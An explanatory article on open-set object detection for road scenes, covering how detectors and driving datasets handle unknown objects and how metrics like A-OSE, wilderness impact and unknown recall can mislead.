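# Open-set object detection of unknown road users and objects

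## Object detectors, their class lists and the objects left out

Open-set object detection is the computer vision problem of finding and naming familiar objects in images that also contain unfamiliar kinds of objects. An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds and names the object's class, such as car, pedestrian or traffic light. Engineers choose the list of classes before training the detector on images in which people have already drawn and named the boxes. No list covers everything on a road. A class is known if annotators labelled it in the training data. Objects of any other class, such as a camel, a mattress or a wheelchair if nobody labelled them, are unknown. An open-set detector should still find objects of the known classes without mistaking unknown objects for them. In the stronger version of the task, it should also draw boxes around the unknown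 objects and mark them "unknown".

### From an image to a set of boxes

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary detector as a function that takes an image and returns boxes and class scores for a predefined set of classes. Training pushes the detector to box objects in those classes and nothing else. Everything else counts as background, which includes sky and tarmac but also a mattress in a training image if no one drew a box around it.

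Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, while single-stage detectors such as YOLO go straight from the image to classified boxes and run faster (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Open World Object Detection*). The proposal stage matters for unknown objects because it scores each region for objectness, which is how likely the region is to contain an object of any class. A third design, DETR, uses a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) to predict boxes and classes directly.

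The raw output contains far too many boxes, so two filters reduce the number. The first discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. According to Montoya and colleagues, engineers usually pick the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes, so unknown objects do not affect the choice. The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, since one parked car can produce a dozen overlapping boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats the process with the highest-scoring box left. Many implementations compare only boxes of the same class, so a rickshaw can end up with one box marked "car" and another marked "motorcycle". DETR does not use this step because its training pairs each labelled object with exactly one predicted box, which teaches the model not to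 produce duplicates.

An ordinary detector either gives an unknown object a box with a known class, when that box clears the threshold, or gives it no box. Montoya and colleagues class both outcomes as safety-critical. A detector needs an additional mechanism to return a box marked "unknown".

### Hits, misses and average precision

An evaluator checks a predicted box against the box an annotator drew. The measure is usually intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together. If a car's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 50 tall, a predicted box of the same size placed 20 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. The same error on a pedestrian 20 pixels wide gives an IoU of zero. Three-dimensional boxes have a similar problem, so *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues,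 2019), which introduced a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead.

A predicted box is a true positive if it overlaps a labelled object of the same class well enough, often with an IoU of 0.5 or more. Otherwise it is a false positive. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Suppose a street has five labelled cars and one unlabelled camel. A detector returns four boxes marked "car", three on cars and one on the camel. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5.

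Raising the confidence threshold usually buys precision at the cost of recall. Average precision puts the whole trade-off into one number. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, define it as

$$AP = 100 \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\, dr$$

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. For every level of recall, one takes the best precision available at that recall or higher, and then averages. Say the detector's scores rank its four boxes in the order car, car, camel, car. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, then zero, because two cars never got a box. Average precision is 55. Mean average precision repeats the sum for each class and averages the results.

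If the detector puts no box on the camel, average precision rises to 60. A detector that misses the camel therefore scores higher than one that labels it a car, and a detector can score a perfect 100 while missing every camel in the test set. Open-set error measures exist largely because ordinary scores do not count these misses.

Average recall, the other summary metric often used in this field, is recall averaged over a series of IoU thresholds, commonly from 0.5 to 0.95, usually with a cap on the number of boxes per image. A loose box around a lorry counts as a detection at 0.5 and a miss at 0.9. Extra boxes within the cap don't lower the score, which suits tests of unknown objects because an extra box may well contain a real object that no annotator labelled.

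### What the driving datasets label

Most class lists in the research literature come from public driving datasets. KITTI (2012) is the oldest of the five datasets below. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first large-scale driving dataset to combine several sensors with three-dimensional boxes.

| Dataset | Classes with boxes | Some road objects with no class of their own |
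|---|---|---|
| KITTI | car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram, "misc" | buses, motorcycles, animals, trailers |
| nuScenes (detection task) | car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, barrier | animals, debris, ambulances, strollers, wheelchairs |
| BDD100K | pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light, traffic sign | animals, debris, trailers, traffic cones |
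| Waymo Open (camera images) | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | animals, debris, traffic cones, signs |
| SODA10M | car, truck, pedestrian, tram, cyclist, tricycle | buses, animals, debris, traffic cones |

*The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, describes a "misc" class that covers all other categories, such as trailers and Segways. Whether a KITTI trailer is an unknown object therefore depends on whether a researcher trains on "misc" or discards it.

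The nuScenes annotators boxed objects in 23 classes, but the standard detection task uses only ten. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Rigid and bendy buses became one class, and adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". The task leaves out nine classes: animals, debris, pushable or pullable objects, bicycle racks, ambulances, police cars, personal mobility devices, strollers and wheelchairs. Yet the team had chosen some of the scenes because they contained rare things such as ambulances and animals.

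Most of the removed classes have few boxes. The *data card nuScenes* lists 395 boxes for personal mobility devices, 503 for wheelchairs, 1,072 for strollers and 3,016 for debris, compared with 152,087 for barriers. But pushable or pullable objects, such as bins and trolleys, have 24,605 boxes, well above the cut-off, so rarity cannot explain why that class was removed.

Even objects of a known class can lack boxes. Fong and colleagues report that the nuScenes team discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points (lidar is a laser scanner that measures distance), reasoning that such boxes probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. A car that is clearly visible on camera but too far away for the lidar and radar may therefore have no box.

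Annotators drew boxes for few classes in BDD100K and Waymo Open but labelled pixels for many. Vis4D, a software library for vision research, lists ten box classes for BDD100K. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, also labelled every pixel in images from 10,000 of the dataset's videos, using 40 classes. Sun and colleagues had annotators draw boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in Waymo's camera images; signs have boxes only in the lidar data. Waymo also provides pixel labels in 28 classes for 100,000 camera images. These classes include trailers, construction cones, birds and ground animals, so a dog in one of these images has pixel labels but no box for training a detector.

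SODA10M has 5,000 labelled training images, containing 41,110 boxes, and ten million unlabelled images, according to *Dual-Curriculum Teacher for Domain-Inconsistent Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022). The paper trained detectors on the labelled images and one million of the unlabelled ones. Without an inventory of the objects in those million images, nobody can say which unknown objects appeared in the training data.

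An object can be unknown to a detector in two ways. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, distinguish unseen objects, which are absent from the training images, from unlabelled ones, which are present but have no box. They consider the unseen case the more realistic test and give the electric scooter as an example for self-driving cars. However, nuScenes contains 395 boxed personal mobility devices that are dropped from its detection task, so a scooter may be unlabelled rather than unseen for a detector trained on that dataset. Training on the task's ten classes treats "no box" as the correct answer for every such object, including strollers.

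### Four tasks with similar names

Researchers have attacked the problem under several headings, and the headings do not mean the same thing.

Out-of-distribution object detection scores the boxes that a detector has already produced and flags those that do not seem to belong to a known class. This can catch the mistake if the detector put a "car" box on the camel, but not if it missed the camel, because there is then no box to score. Ammar and colleagues note that these methods do not aim to improve the detection of unknown objects.

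The term "open-set object detection" has been used in two senses. In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) point out that early studies measured only how well a detector finds known objects without being distracted by unknown ones, while later studies also required it to draw boxes around the unknown objects. They consider the later version ill-posed because a detector needs some criterion for what to box, and "any object at all" doesn't provide one. It is unclear, for example, whether a car's tyre or wing mirror counts as an object. They propose looking for unknown classes only within a broader known category, such as unfamiliar signs among traffic signs. That makes scoring less ambiguous, but it would do little to help a car detect a mattress on the road. The problem they describe still affects any count of "missed" unknown objects.

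An open-world object detector also learns new classes over time. It draws boxes around unknown objects, a person or an automatic tool names some of them, and the detector learns those classes while keeping the old ones. According to Li and colleagues, the usual benchmark divides the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, into four groups of 20 and introduces them one group at a time.

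An open-vocabulary detector is trained on images and text and looks for the classes named in a prompt, so "camel" can produce a box around a camel even if no annotator ever boxed one. Someone must still think to name the class. Li and colleagues distinguish open-vocabulary detection from open-world detection, where the detector has no text about the new class. Some papers say "open-set" when they mean open-vocabulary. For example, Grounding DINO, a well-known 2023 detector that works from text prompts, has "open-set object detection" in the title of its paper.

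Specialists don't label these methods consistently. Hosoya and colleagues tested ORE, VOS and OpenDet and called all three open-set detectors. Ammar and colleagues classify ORE as open-world detection, VOS as out-of-distribution detection and OpenDet as open-set detection. Readers comparing results therefore need to check what each method was built to do rather than rely on its label.

### New classes and odd examples

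A detector may miss a camel on the road because it never learned that class. It may also miss a cyclist towing a cart, which is an unusual example of a class it did learn. Yu and colleagues had the second problem in mind when they set out to capture rare appearances and poses within BDD100K's own categories. More such variety should help with the cyclist, but it adds no label for the camel. *CODA* (2022) uses the term "corner case" for the rare objects it collects from real roads, and the term can cover either kind.

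This section covers objects from new classes, and which classes count as new depends on the class list. An ambulance is an unknown object in the nuScenes detection task, which has no class for it. It is a known object in *Mixed Signals*, a 2025 dataset with one class for emergency vehicles and another for electric scooters and hoverboards. *SalienDet* (2023), an open-set study that used camera images from the nuScenes family, merged emergency vehicles into "car", so its detector should recognise an ambulance as a car despite its unusual appearance. The study also excluded animals, on the grounds that they had very few instances and that drivers rarely meet them. That is sensible for an ordinary detector, but animals are among the objects most worth including in a test of unknown objects.

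## How an unknown object becomes a known class or background

Suppose a Faster R-CNN detector trained on PASCAL VOC processes a camera image of a deer beside a road. PASCAL VOC is a collection of everyday photographs, and many experiments on unknown objects use it for training. Its 20 labelled classes include horse, cow, sheep, dog, car, bus and person, but not deer. In a typical driving dataset, the closest class to a deer might be pedestrian or bicycle.

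### Through a two-stage detector

The detector first turns the image into a grid of features, which are numbers describing the shapes and textures at each location. It then lays template boxes, called anchors, over the grid in many sizes and proportions. The region proposal network gives each anchor an objectness score and shifts its edges to fit whatever is there. Only the highest-scoring regions go further. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) reports about 1,000 of them for a 640 by 480 image. If none of these regions fits the deer, either because no anchor fitted it well or because the anchors that did scored too low, the later stages cannot classify it and it gets no box. The network learned objectness from boxes around the 20 known classes, so a deer, which looks rather like a horse, should be more likely to pass this stage than a mattress.

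A classifier then gives each region 21 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the 20 classes and one for background. At the same time, a regressor adjusts the edges of the box. The standard design makes a separate adjustment for each class, so one region can produce slightly different boxes for "horse" and "cow".

The detector can keep a region even when background is its most likely class. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues, 2020), the first formal study of open-set detection, explains that these detectors check each class probability separately, without comparing it to the background score. They do this because background can outscore the correct class even on a known object.

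The score threshold determines whether the detector reports an unknown object as a known class or treats it as background. Suppose the region around a deer gets 0.70 for background, 0.18 for horse, 0.07 for cow and 0.05 spread over the remaining classes. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector returns a "horse" box and a "cow" box. With 0.1 it returns only the "horse" box, and with 0.3 it returns nothing.

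Han, Ren and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* by training Faster R-CNN on VOC and testing it on six mixtures of VOC and COCO images. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the number of unknown objects detected as a known class by 21 to 24% in every mixture. In one mixture, the count fell from 15,118 to 11,941, while average precision on the known classes fell by about half a point. But at the higher threshold, the detector missed these objects instead of mislabeling them. Researchers keep thresholds this low to trace the whole precision-recall curve. A vehicle would probably use a higher threshold, so it would mislabel fewer unknown objects than these counts suggest and miss more.

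Duplicate removal can cause more errors. If the deer partly hides a real horse and the deer's "horse" box has the higher score, duplicate removal may delete the real horse's box. It can also keep a loose box around the deer and delete a tighter one, because a high-scoring box does not always fit well.

Miller and colleagues tested two detectors trained on COCO, Faster R-CNN and the single-stage RetinaNet, on 36,335 labelled COCO objects and traced each miss to the component that failed. Faster R-CNN missed 30% of the objects and RetinaNet 33%. The proposal stage accounted for about 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses but only 6% of RetinaNet's, because RetinaNet classifies all of its roughly 163,000 anchors without filtering them first. The classifier caused most of the other misses. It mistook a well-placed region for background in about 59% of all Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's.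 The regressor caused almost none of the misses.

All of these objects belonged to known classes, so the shares may not hold for a deer. Nobody trained the network to propose deer, so the proposal stage could well miss more of them. In another of the paper's tests, which is closer to this problem, a humanoid robot photographed books, bottles and cups at odd angles. The detector missed objects mainly because it confused them with another known class rather than with background, so an unfamiliar appearance does not reliably leave an object without a box.

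### Three ways to score a class

Early detectors such as OverFeat had no background option, so they had to assign every region to a known class. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, describe the same forced choice in image classifiers. Designers abandoned detectors without a background option because they produced too many false boxes. Dhamija and colleagues sort the designs that replaced them into three families.

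Faster R-CNN and the single-stage detector SSD learn a background class from regions without a labelled object. This works to the extent that new backgrounds resemble those in the training images. These images can contain only a small sample of the things not on the class list, and Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject the rest.

RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, an approach known as one-versus-rest, so the scores need not add up to 1. This suits a region showing a person on a chair with a cat on their lap, where all three classes should score high. It also means that a deer can score both 0.8 for horse and 0.7 for cow. The detector treats the deer as background only if all 20 class scores stay below the threshold.

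The early YOLO detectors add an objectness score and multiply it by the class score. If the deer gets 0.9 for objectness and 0.6 for horse, the "horse" box scores 0.54. Objectness was meant to be the probability that a region contains a *known* object, so a deer should score low and reduce the product. Dhamija and colleagues found that many unknown objects also score high, and suggest reading the number as "generic objectness". The score therefore helps to reject sky and tarmac but is much less useful for rejecting deer. Later versions such as YOLOv8 have no separate objectness score and rate each class independently, like RetinaNet.

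### Why a known class has no outer edge

None of these designs limits how far from the training examples a region can be and still count as a horse. The reason lies in the last step of the classifier. By then the network has reduced the region to a list of numbers, the feature vector f, and it computes a score for class k as a weighted sum of them:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$$

In a one-versus-rest detector, the class clears a threshold τ when

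$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_k}} \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_k \cdot f + b_k \ge \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The right-hand side is a constant. The condition therefore accepts every point on one side of a flat surface, however far away it lies.

Suppose there are only two features, one that responds to long legs and one that responds to a mane, and the horse score is their sum minus 4. A typical training horse has the values 3 and 3, which gives a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. A deer with very long legs and no mane might have the values 7 and 0, which gives a score of 3 and a confidence of 0.95. The deer gets a higher confidence than the typical horse even though it is unlike every horse in the training images.

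A background class adds one more weighted sum, and the detector now labels a region a horse if the horse score beats the others by enough. This excludes the part of feature space where the training backgrounds lay, but nothing in the training makes the boundary close around the horses. An objectness score doesn't close it either if unknown objects score high on it. The result is open-space risk, the risk of giving a known label to something far from all the training examples. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that neither a background class nor one-versus-rest scoring bounds this risk.

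Han and colleagues used a classifier that compares feature vectors by direction and ignores their length, so a point farther out in the same direction no longer gets a higher confidence score. They report that their modified baseline, which included this change, did not improve open-set performance by itself. A deer whose feature vector points in roughly the same direction as those of horses is still classified as a horse.

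The geometry shows that the classifier offers no guarantee, but not how often a real deer will land among the horses, which depends on the features the network has learned. Similarity to the known classes seems to matter a great deal. West and Khoshelham report that detectors that take text prompts tend to mislabel unknown objects that share features with a known class and to ignore objects that are very different. If ordinary detectors behave the same way, a deer is more likely to be labelled a "horse" under the VOC class list, and more likely to get no box under a driving list without animals.

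### The 2020 comparison

Dhamija and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2, one detector from each family. They added images of unknown objects to an ordinary test set and measured how much precision on the known classes fell, using a metric they call wilderness impact. In an image of an elephant, which is not a VOC class, Faster R-CNN detected a "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and a "horse" with 0.93. In another example, a detector found a "train" in plain background with a confidence of 0.86.

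According to summaries of the results by Han and colleagues and by Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Faster R-CNN coped best with unknown objects. Its background class may explain this, but so may its proposal stage, which removes many regions before classification and which the other two detectors lack. SSD has a background class but no proposal stage, so testing it under the same conditions would help to separate the two explanations.

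Joseph and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on a mixture of this kind. Its mean average precision was 81.86 on the VOC test images and fell to 77.09 after they added an equal number of COCO images with unknown objects. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) describes a similar set-up, with 4,952 added images that contain no VOC class. In such a test, every box the detector draws on the added images is a false positive. Some of those boxes may be on plain background, like the "train", so the whole drop can't be attributed to unknown objects.

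The size of the fall also depends on how many images the tester adds. Han and colleagues varied the number, again with a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC:

| COCO images added per VOC test image | Mean average precision on known classes | Unknown objects detected as a known class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.10 | – |
| 0.5 | 77.97 | 6,015 |
| 1 | 74.52 | 12,409 |
| 4 | 63.92 | 48,618 |

Every row uses the same detector. The number of wrong labels rises almost in proportion to the number of added images, so the detector's tendency to mislabel an unknown object hardly changes, yet average precision drops by 16 points. A drop in average precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of known and unknown objects in the test images. On an ordinary road, known objects greatly outnumber unknown ones, so even a detector that labelled every deer a horse would lose little average precision.

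### Detectors without a proposal stage

Transformer detectors of the DETR type start from a fixed number of queries, which are slots that can each return one object. RT-DETR, a version fast enough for video, normally uses 300. Its encoder scores every location in the feature grid for the known classes, and the 300 best locations become the starting points of the queries. This early filter takes the place of Faster R-CNN's region proposal network, which, at least in principle, scores regions for objectness in general. Because RT-DETR's filter scores locations by their resemblance to the known classes instead, an object that resembles none of them may never get a query of its own.

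For the final classification step, the original DETR has a "no object" option that works like a background class, while RT-DETR gives each class an independent score, as RetinaNet does. Both compute these scores as weighted sums of features, so the region of feature space assigned to a class still has no outer boundary.

These detectors don't need duplicate removal because training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query. The pairing doesn't cover unlabelled objects, so queries don't learn to avoid boxing a deer that another query has already boxed. The standard RT-DETR code also ranks every combination of query and class before it picks the final boxes, so a single query can return the same box twice, once as "horse" and once as "cow".

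### What the training images teach about unlabelled objects

The deer may be entirely new to the detector, but if deer appeared without boxes in the training images, the detector has already learned something about them.

During training, Faster R-CNN compares each region with the boxes that annotators drew. A region that overlaps a labelled horse with an IoU of at least 0.5 gets "horse" as its correct answer, and a region that overlaps no labelled box gets "background". Imagine a training photograph of a horse and rider with an unlabelled deer behind them. A region that fits the deer perfectly overlaps no labelled box, so its correct answer is background. The penalty for that region is

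$$L = -\log p_{\text{background}}$$

which is 1.2 if the detector gives background a probability of 0.3, and 0.1 if it gives 0.9. Training reduces the penalty by adjusting the weights until things that look like deer score higher for background. The region proposal network gets a similar lesson, since anchors on the deer count as examples of "no object".

Joseph and colleagues see the treatment of unlabelled objects in training as the basic difference between detection and image classification. A classifier usually trains on photographs that each show one labelled thing, while a detector trains on whole scenes, in which unlabelled objects are "explicitly learned as background".

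How strongly a detector learns to treat an unlabelled object as background should depend on how often the object appears in the training images. A single deer among thousands of images will have little effect, but strollers on a city pavement may appear repeatedly. The effect also depends on the detector's design. Faster R-CNN trains its classifier on a sample of the proposed regions, which are more likely to include a deer than a patch of sky. RetinaNet's training gives extra weight to the regions it gets most wrong, so if it scores an unlabelled deer as a horse with 0.8 confidence, that region produces an unusually large correction.

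Training never corrects the detector's response to an object that is absent from the training images, so the object's label depends on what its features resemble. Other things being equal, one would therefore expect objects that appeared in training without labels to get no box more often, and unseen objects to get a wrong label more often. Few tests can check this, because most don't separate the two groups. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticises the evaluation protocols of its time for mixing objects the detector had seen as background with objects it had never seen. Dhamija and colleagues had introduced the category "mixed unknown" for objects that may or may not have been in the training images.

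Joseph and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN detected 13,396 unknown test objects as one of the 20 VOC classes. A reference detector that also had labels for the unknown classes still made 7,080 such errors. Labels seem to have prevented about half of the mistakes, although the reference detector may also have seen more training images. Some confusion between similar classes is ordinary classification error, and better handling of unknown objects won't remove it.

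If a vehicle's detector learns deer as background, it makes fewer wrong-label errors because it has become worse at noticing deer. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* observes that a detector that treated every unknown object as background would get the best possible score on one version of wilderness impact.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem when they have boxes for a class they dropped, such as the animals in nuScenes. They can exclude those regions from the training loss, so the detector isn't trained to treat them as objects or as background. They can't do this for objects that nobody boxed.

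### Where the deer can end up

An unknown object can meet with five outcomes.

| Outcome | How it comes about |
|---|---|
| A box with a known class | The score for "horse" clears the threshold |
| A box marked "unknown" | An added mechanism rejects the known classes but keeps the box |
| No box | No region fits the deer, or every class score falls below the threshold |
| A badly placed box | The box covers only part of the deer, or the deer together with something next to it |
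| Two boxes with conflicting labels | Two classes clear the threshold, and duplicate removal compares only boxes of the same class |

The outcomes can overlap, since a badly placed box also has a label. If an annotator's box around the deer is 120 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the detector draws a box 110 wide and 75 tall around the body, leaving out the head and legs, the IoU is 0.46. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, an evaluator records a false positive on background and a missed deer, even though the detector responded to the animal. For a car that only needs to detect an obstacle, this box is much better than no box.

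Conflicting boxes on one object can come from a single region or from two neighbouring ones. In a one-versus-rest detector, a single region can score high for two classes. In Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities for one region add up to 1, so when it detected an elephant as a cow with 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, the two boxes must have come from neighbouring regions. A detector with an "unknown" label can also put an "unknown" box and a "horse" box on the same deer.

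A stricter filter that compares boxes of all classes would still leave the elephant with one wrong label. It could also delete correct boxes when two known objects overlap heavily, such as a rider and a bicycle. If engineers keep the ordinary filter, the elephant counts as two errors when the evaluator counts wrongly labelled boxes, but as one when the evaluator counts wrongly labelled objects.

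## Measuring what happens to unknown objects

To find out how often a detector calls a deer a horse, and how often it gives the deer no box, an evaluator needs test images in which annotators have boxed the deer. The evaluator then looks for a predicted box that fits each labelled unknown object, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. Montoya and colleagues sort the objects into three groups. True positives (TP_U) have a fitting box marked "unknown", misclassified objects (FN_M) have a fitting box with a known class, and ignored objects (FN_D) have no fitting box. Together they make up all the labelled unknown objects:

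$$N_U = TP_U + FN_M + FN_D$$

A deer whose only predicted box is badly placed counts as ignored. If a deer has one box marked "unknown" and another marked "horse", it fits two groups, and the evaluator has to pick one. Hosoya and colleagues often saw such pairs in the detectors they tested, so this choice can affect results.

Suppose a test set has 200 annotated unknown objects. A detector classifies 30 of them as known classes, marks 20 as "unknown" and draws no box around the other 150. It also draws 1,000 other boxes labelled with known classes. Of these, 900 are correct and 100 are ordinary false positives, such as a "pedestrian" box on a lamp post.

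### Wrong labels and missing boxes

Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as a known class. Later papers trace it to *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), which used a detector's uncertainty to reject doubtful boxes. In the example it is 30. The number means little without the size of the test set, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of labelled unknown objects to get the normalised open-set error (nOSE):

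$$nOSE = \frac{FN_M}{N_U} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

Neither measure distinguishes an object marked "unknown" from one without a box. Unknown recall does, because it is the share of unknown objects that the detector boxes and marks "unknown":

$$R_U = \frac{TP_U}{N_U} = \frac{20}{200} = 10\%$$

An unknown recall of 10% doesn't by itself show whether the other 90% of unknown objects got a wrong label or no box. Since 15% got a wrong label, the remaining 75% got no box.

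Papers also define A-OSE differently. Montoya and colleagues count objects, while Hosoya and colleagues count predicted boxes. The difference can be large. In one of Hosoya's tests, detectors were trained on 150 bird species and tested on those plus 50 new ones. The test set had 5,794 images with one labelled bird each, and about 1,450 of the birds were unknown. FCOS, a single-stage detector, had an average A-OSE of 17,988, or about 12 wrong boxes per unknown bird. Faster R-CNN had 5,567, or about four per bird. Duplicate removal works class by class, so one bird can keep boxes for many similar species. Dividing these totals by the number of unknown birds would give an "nOSE" far above 100%.

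### Wilderness impact

Wilderness impact (WI), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, expresses the same wrong labels as a loss of precision on the known classes. Let TP and FP be the true and false positives for known classes, leaving out any boxes on unknown objects. The closed-set precision is then

$$P_K = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Every unknown object labelled as a known class adds another false positive. If each such object has one wrong box, the open-set precision is

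$$P_{K \cup U} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+\text{A-OSE}}$$

WI is the ratio of the two precisions, minus one. TP cancels:

$$WI = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1 = \frac{TP+FP+\text{A-OSE}}{TP+FP} - 1 = \frac{\text{A-OSE}}{TP+FP}$$

In the example, precision falls from 0.900 to 0.874, and WI is 30/1,000, or 0.03. This means the detector produces three wrong boxes on unknown objects for every 100 other boxes it assigns to known classes. When an object has several wrong boxes, the formula holds only if A-OSE counts each box.

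WI depends on the mix of objects in the test as well as on the detector, because A-OSE is nOSE times the number of unknown objects. If an evaluator adds 800 unknown objects and the detector mistakes the same share of them for known objects, nOSE stays at 15% but WI rises from 0.03 to 0.15. On a road with one unknown object for every thousand known-class boxes, the same nOSE would give a WI of 0.00015. Ammar and colleagues point out that WI also makes no sense for a test set without known objects, and Montoya and colleagues left it out of their tests for that reason.

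Even recent papers can describe WI inconsistently. *REAL-OW* (2026) correctly describes it in one place as the drop in known-class precision when unknown objects are present, but in another as the degree to which known classes are misclassified as unknown. That is the reverse of misclassifying unknown objects as known, and it has no effect on A-OSE.

### What a higher threshold does to the scores

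Now suppose the engineers raise the confidence threshold and run the same detector on the same images.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects labelled as a known class (A-OSE) | 30 | 5 |
| Unknown objects marked "unknown" | 20 | 5 |
| Unknown objects with no box | 150 | 190 |
| True and false detections of known classes | 900 and 100 | 700 and 20 |
| nOSE | 15% | 2.5% |
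| Unknown recall | 10% | 2.5% |
| WI | 0.03 | 0.007 |

A-OSE falls by five-sixths and WI by about three-quarters because the detector has stopped drawing boxes on 40 unknown objects, not because it has learned anything about them. It now misses 95% of unknown objects, up from 75%, so reading only the A-OSE and WI rows would give the false impression that it handles them much better.

The problem is visible in the drop in unknown recall and the loss of 200 correct detections of known objects. Montoya and colleagues report a similar result in practice. One combination of detector and scoring method had an nOSE of 0.1% and an unknown recall of 4.8%, so about 95% of the unknown objects had no fitting box.

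A low A-OSE is more convincing when unknown recall is high. *REAL-OW* reports the lowest A-OSE and WI and the highest unknown recall among the methods it compares. Raising the threshold can't produce that combination because it would also lower unknown recall.

### Two fixed operating points

The field has settled on fixed thresholds, so research teams usually can't improve their scores by picking a convenient one. Hosoya and colleagues report that earlier studies count A-OSE over all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05 and measure WI at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. They had to confirm the A-OSE threshold from published code because the papers don't state it clearly.

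These conventions describe the detector at two arbitrary points. If the example has 1,000 labelled known objects, the detector's recall on them is 0.9 at the lower threshold and 0.7 at the higher one. The published WI would be measured at a threshold between these two, which the engineers might never use.

A fixed confidence threshold is also a problem because, as Ammar and colleagues note, the same threshold can mean different things for different detectors. If a detector halved all its confidence scores, its boxes would stay in the same order and the detector would be no better, but a threshold of 0.05 would now remove every box that used to score below 0.1. Han and colleagues' results suggest that this change alone would cut the A-OSE of their Faster R-CNN by more than a fifth.

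Hosoya and colleagues plotted A-OSE and WI for several methods over the whole range of thresholds, and the ranking changed with the threshold. A paper that reports results at only one threshold can therefore present a method as the best when it would rank lower at another.

The two measures can also conflict with average precision. In the bird test, Hosoya and colleagues compared an ordinary Faster R-CNN with VOS, a version of it trained on artificial outliers. They turned Faster R-CNN into an open-set detector with a simple rule that marks a box "unknown" if its highest class score isn't sufficiently larger than its second highest.

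| | VOS | Faster R-CNN with the simple rule | FCOS with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OSE | 4,415 | 5,567 | 17,988 |
| WI (× 100) | 20.6 | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Average precision, known classes | 57.5 | 58.0 | 53.5 |
| Average precision, "unknown" | 5.6 | 20.8 | 24.7 |

VOS has the best A-OSE and WI but by far the worst average precision for unknown birds, while FCOS has the best average precision for them despite producing four times as many wrong boxes as VOS. Hosoya and colleagues take this inconsistency as evidence that A-OSE and WI are unsuitable for detectors that are supposed to find unknown objects. The comparison is slightly unfair to VOS, which has no score of its own for ranking "unknown" boxes. The team used its energy value (a number computed from the class scores) instead, and another choice might have given a better result. But the FCOS results don't depend on that choice,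 and they show the same inconsistency.

A-OSE and WI also do not count known objects that a detector marks "unknown". This is easy to exploit with Hosoya and colleagues' simple rule, which marks an object "unknown" unless its highest class score is at least a set multiple of the second highest. For FCOS in the bird test, they raised that multiple in steps from 1.5 to 50. WI fell from 25.6 to 2.4, an apparent tenfold improvement, but average precision on the known species fell from 53.4 to 3.3 because the detector was marking nearly every bird "unknown". Average precision for unknown birds also fell, from 24.7 to 19.7.

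The criticism dates from 2022, but the measures remain in use. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports WI at a recall of 0.8, and both it and *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) report A-OSE. Both papers also report unknown recall and average precision on known classes, so readers can at least check whether a detector achieved a low A-OSE by missing objects.

### Boxes marked "unknown"

Unknown recall does not count false alarms, so a detector that covered every image with thousands of boxes marked "unknown" would score close to 100%. *Knowing the Unknown* therefore limits each detector to 100 boxes per image after duplicate removal. This makes the comparison fairer, although 100 boxes are still far more than the number of objects in most street scenes.

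Unknown precision measures the false alarms. It is the share of boxes marked "unknown" that fit a labelled unknown object:

$$P_U = \frac{TP_U}{TP_U + FP_U}$$

If the detector in the example drew 80 "unknown" boxes at the lower threshold, including the 20 correct ones, its unknown precision would be 25%. If it drew ten at the higher threshold, including the five correct ones, unknown precision would rise to 50%, while unknown recall would fall to 2.5%. A detector that marks one obvious camel "unknown" and ignores everything else has an unknown precision of 100%.

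The unknown F1 score, which Li and colleagues list among the less common measures, combines precision and recall at one threshold:

$$F1_U = \frac{2\,P_U R_U}{P_U + R_U}$$

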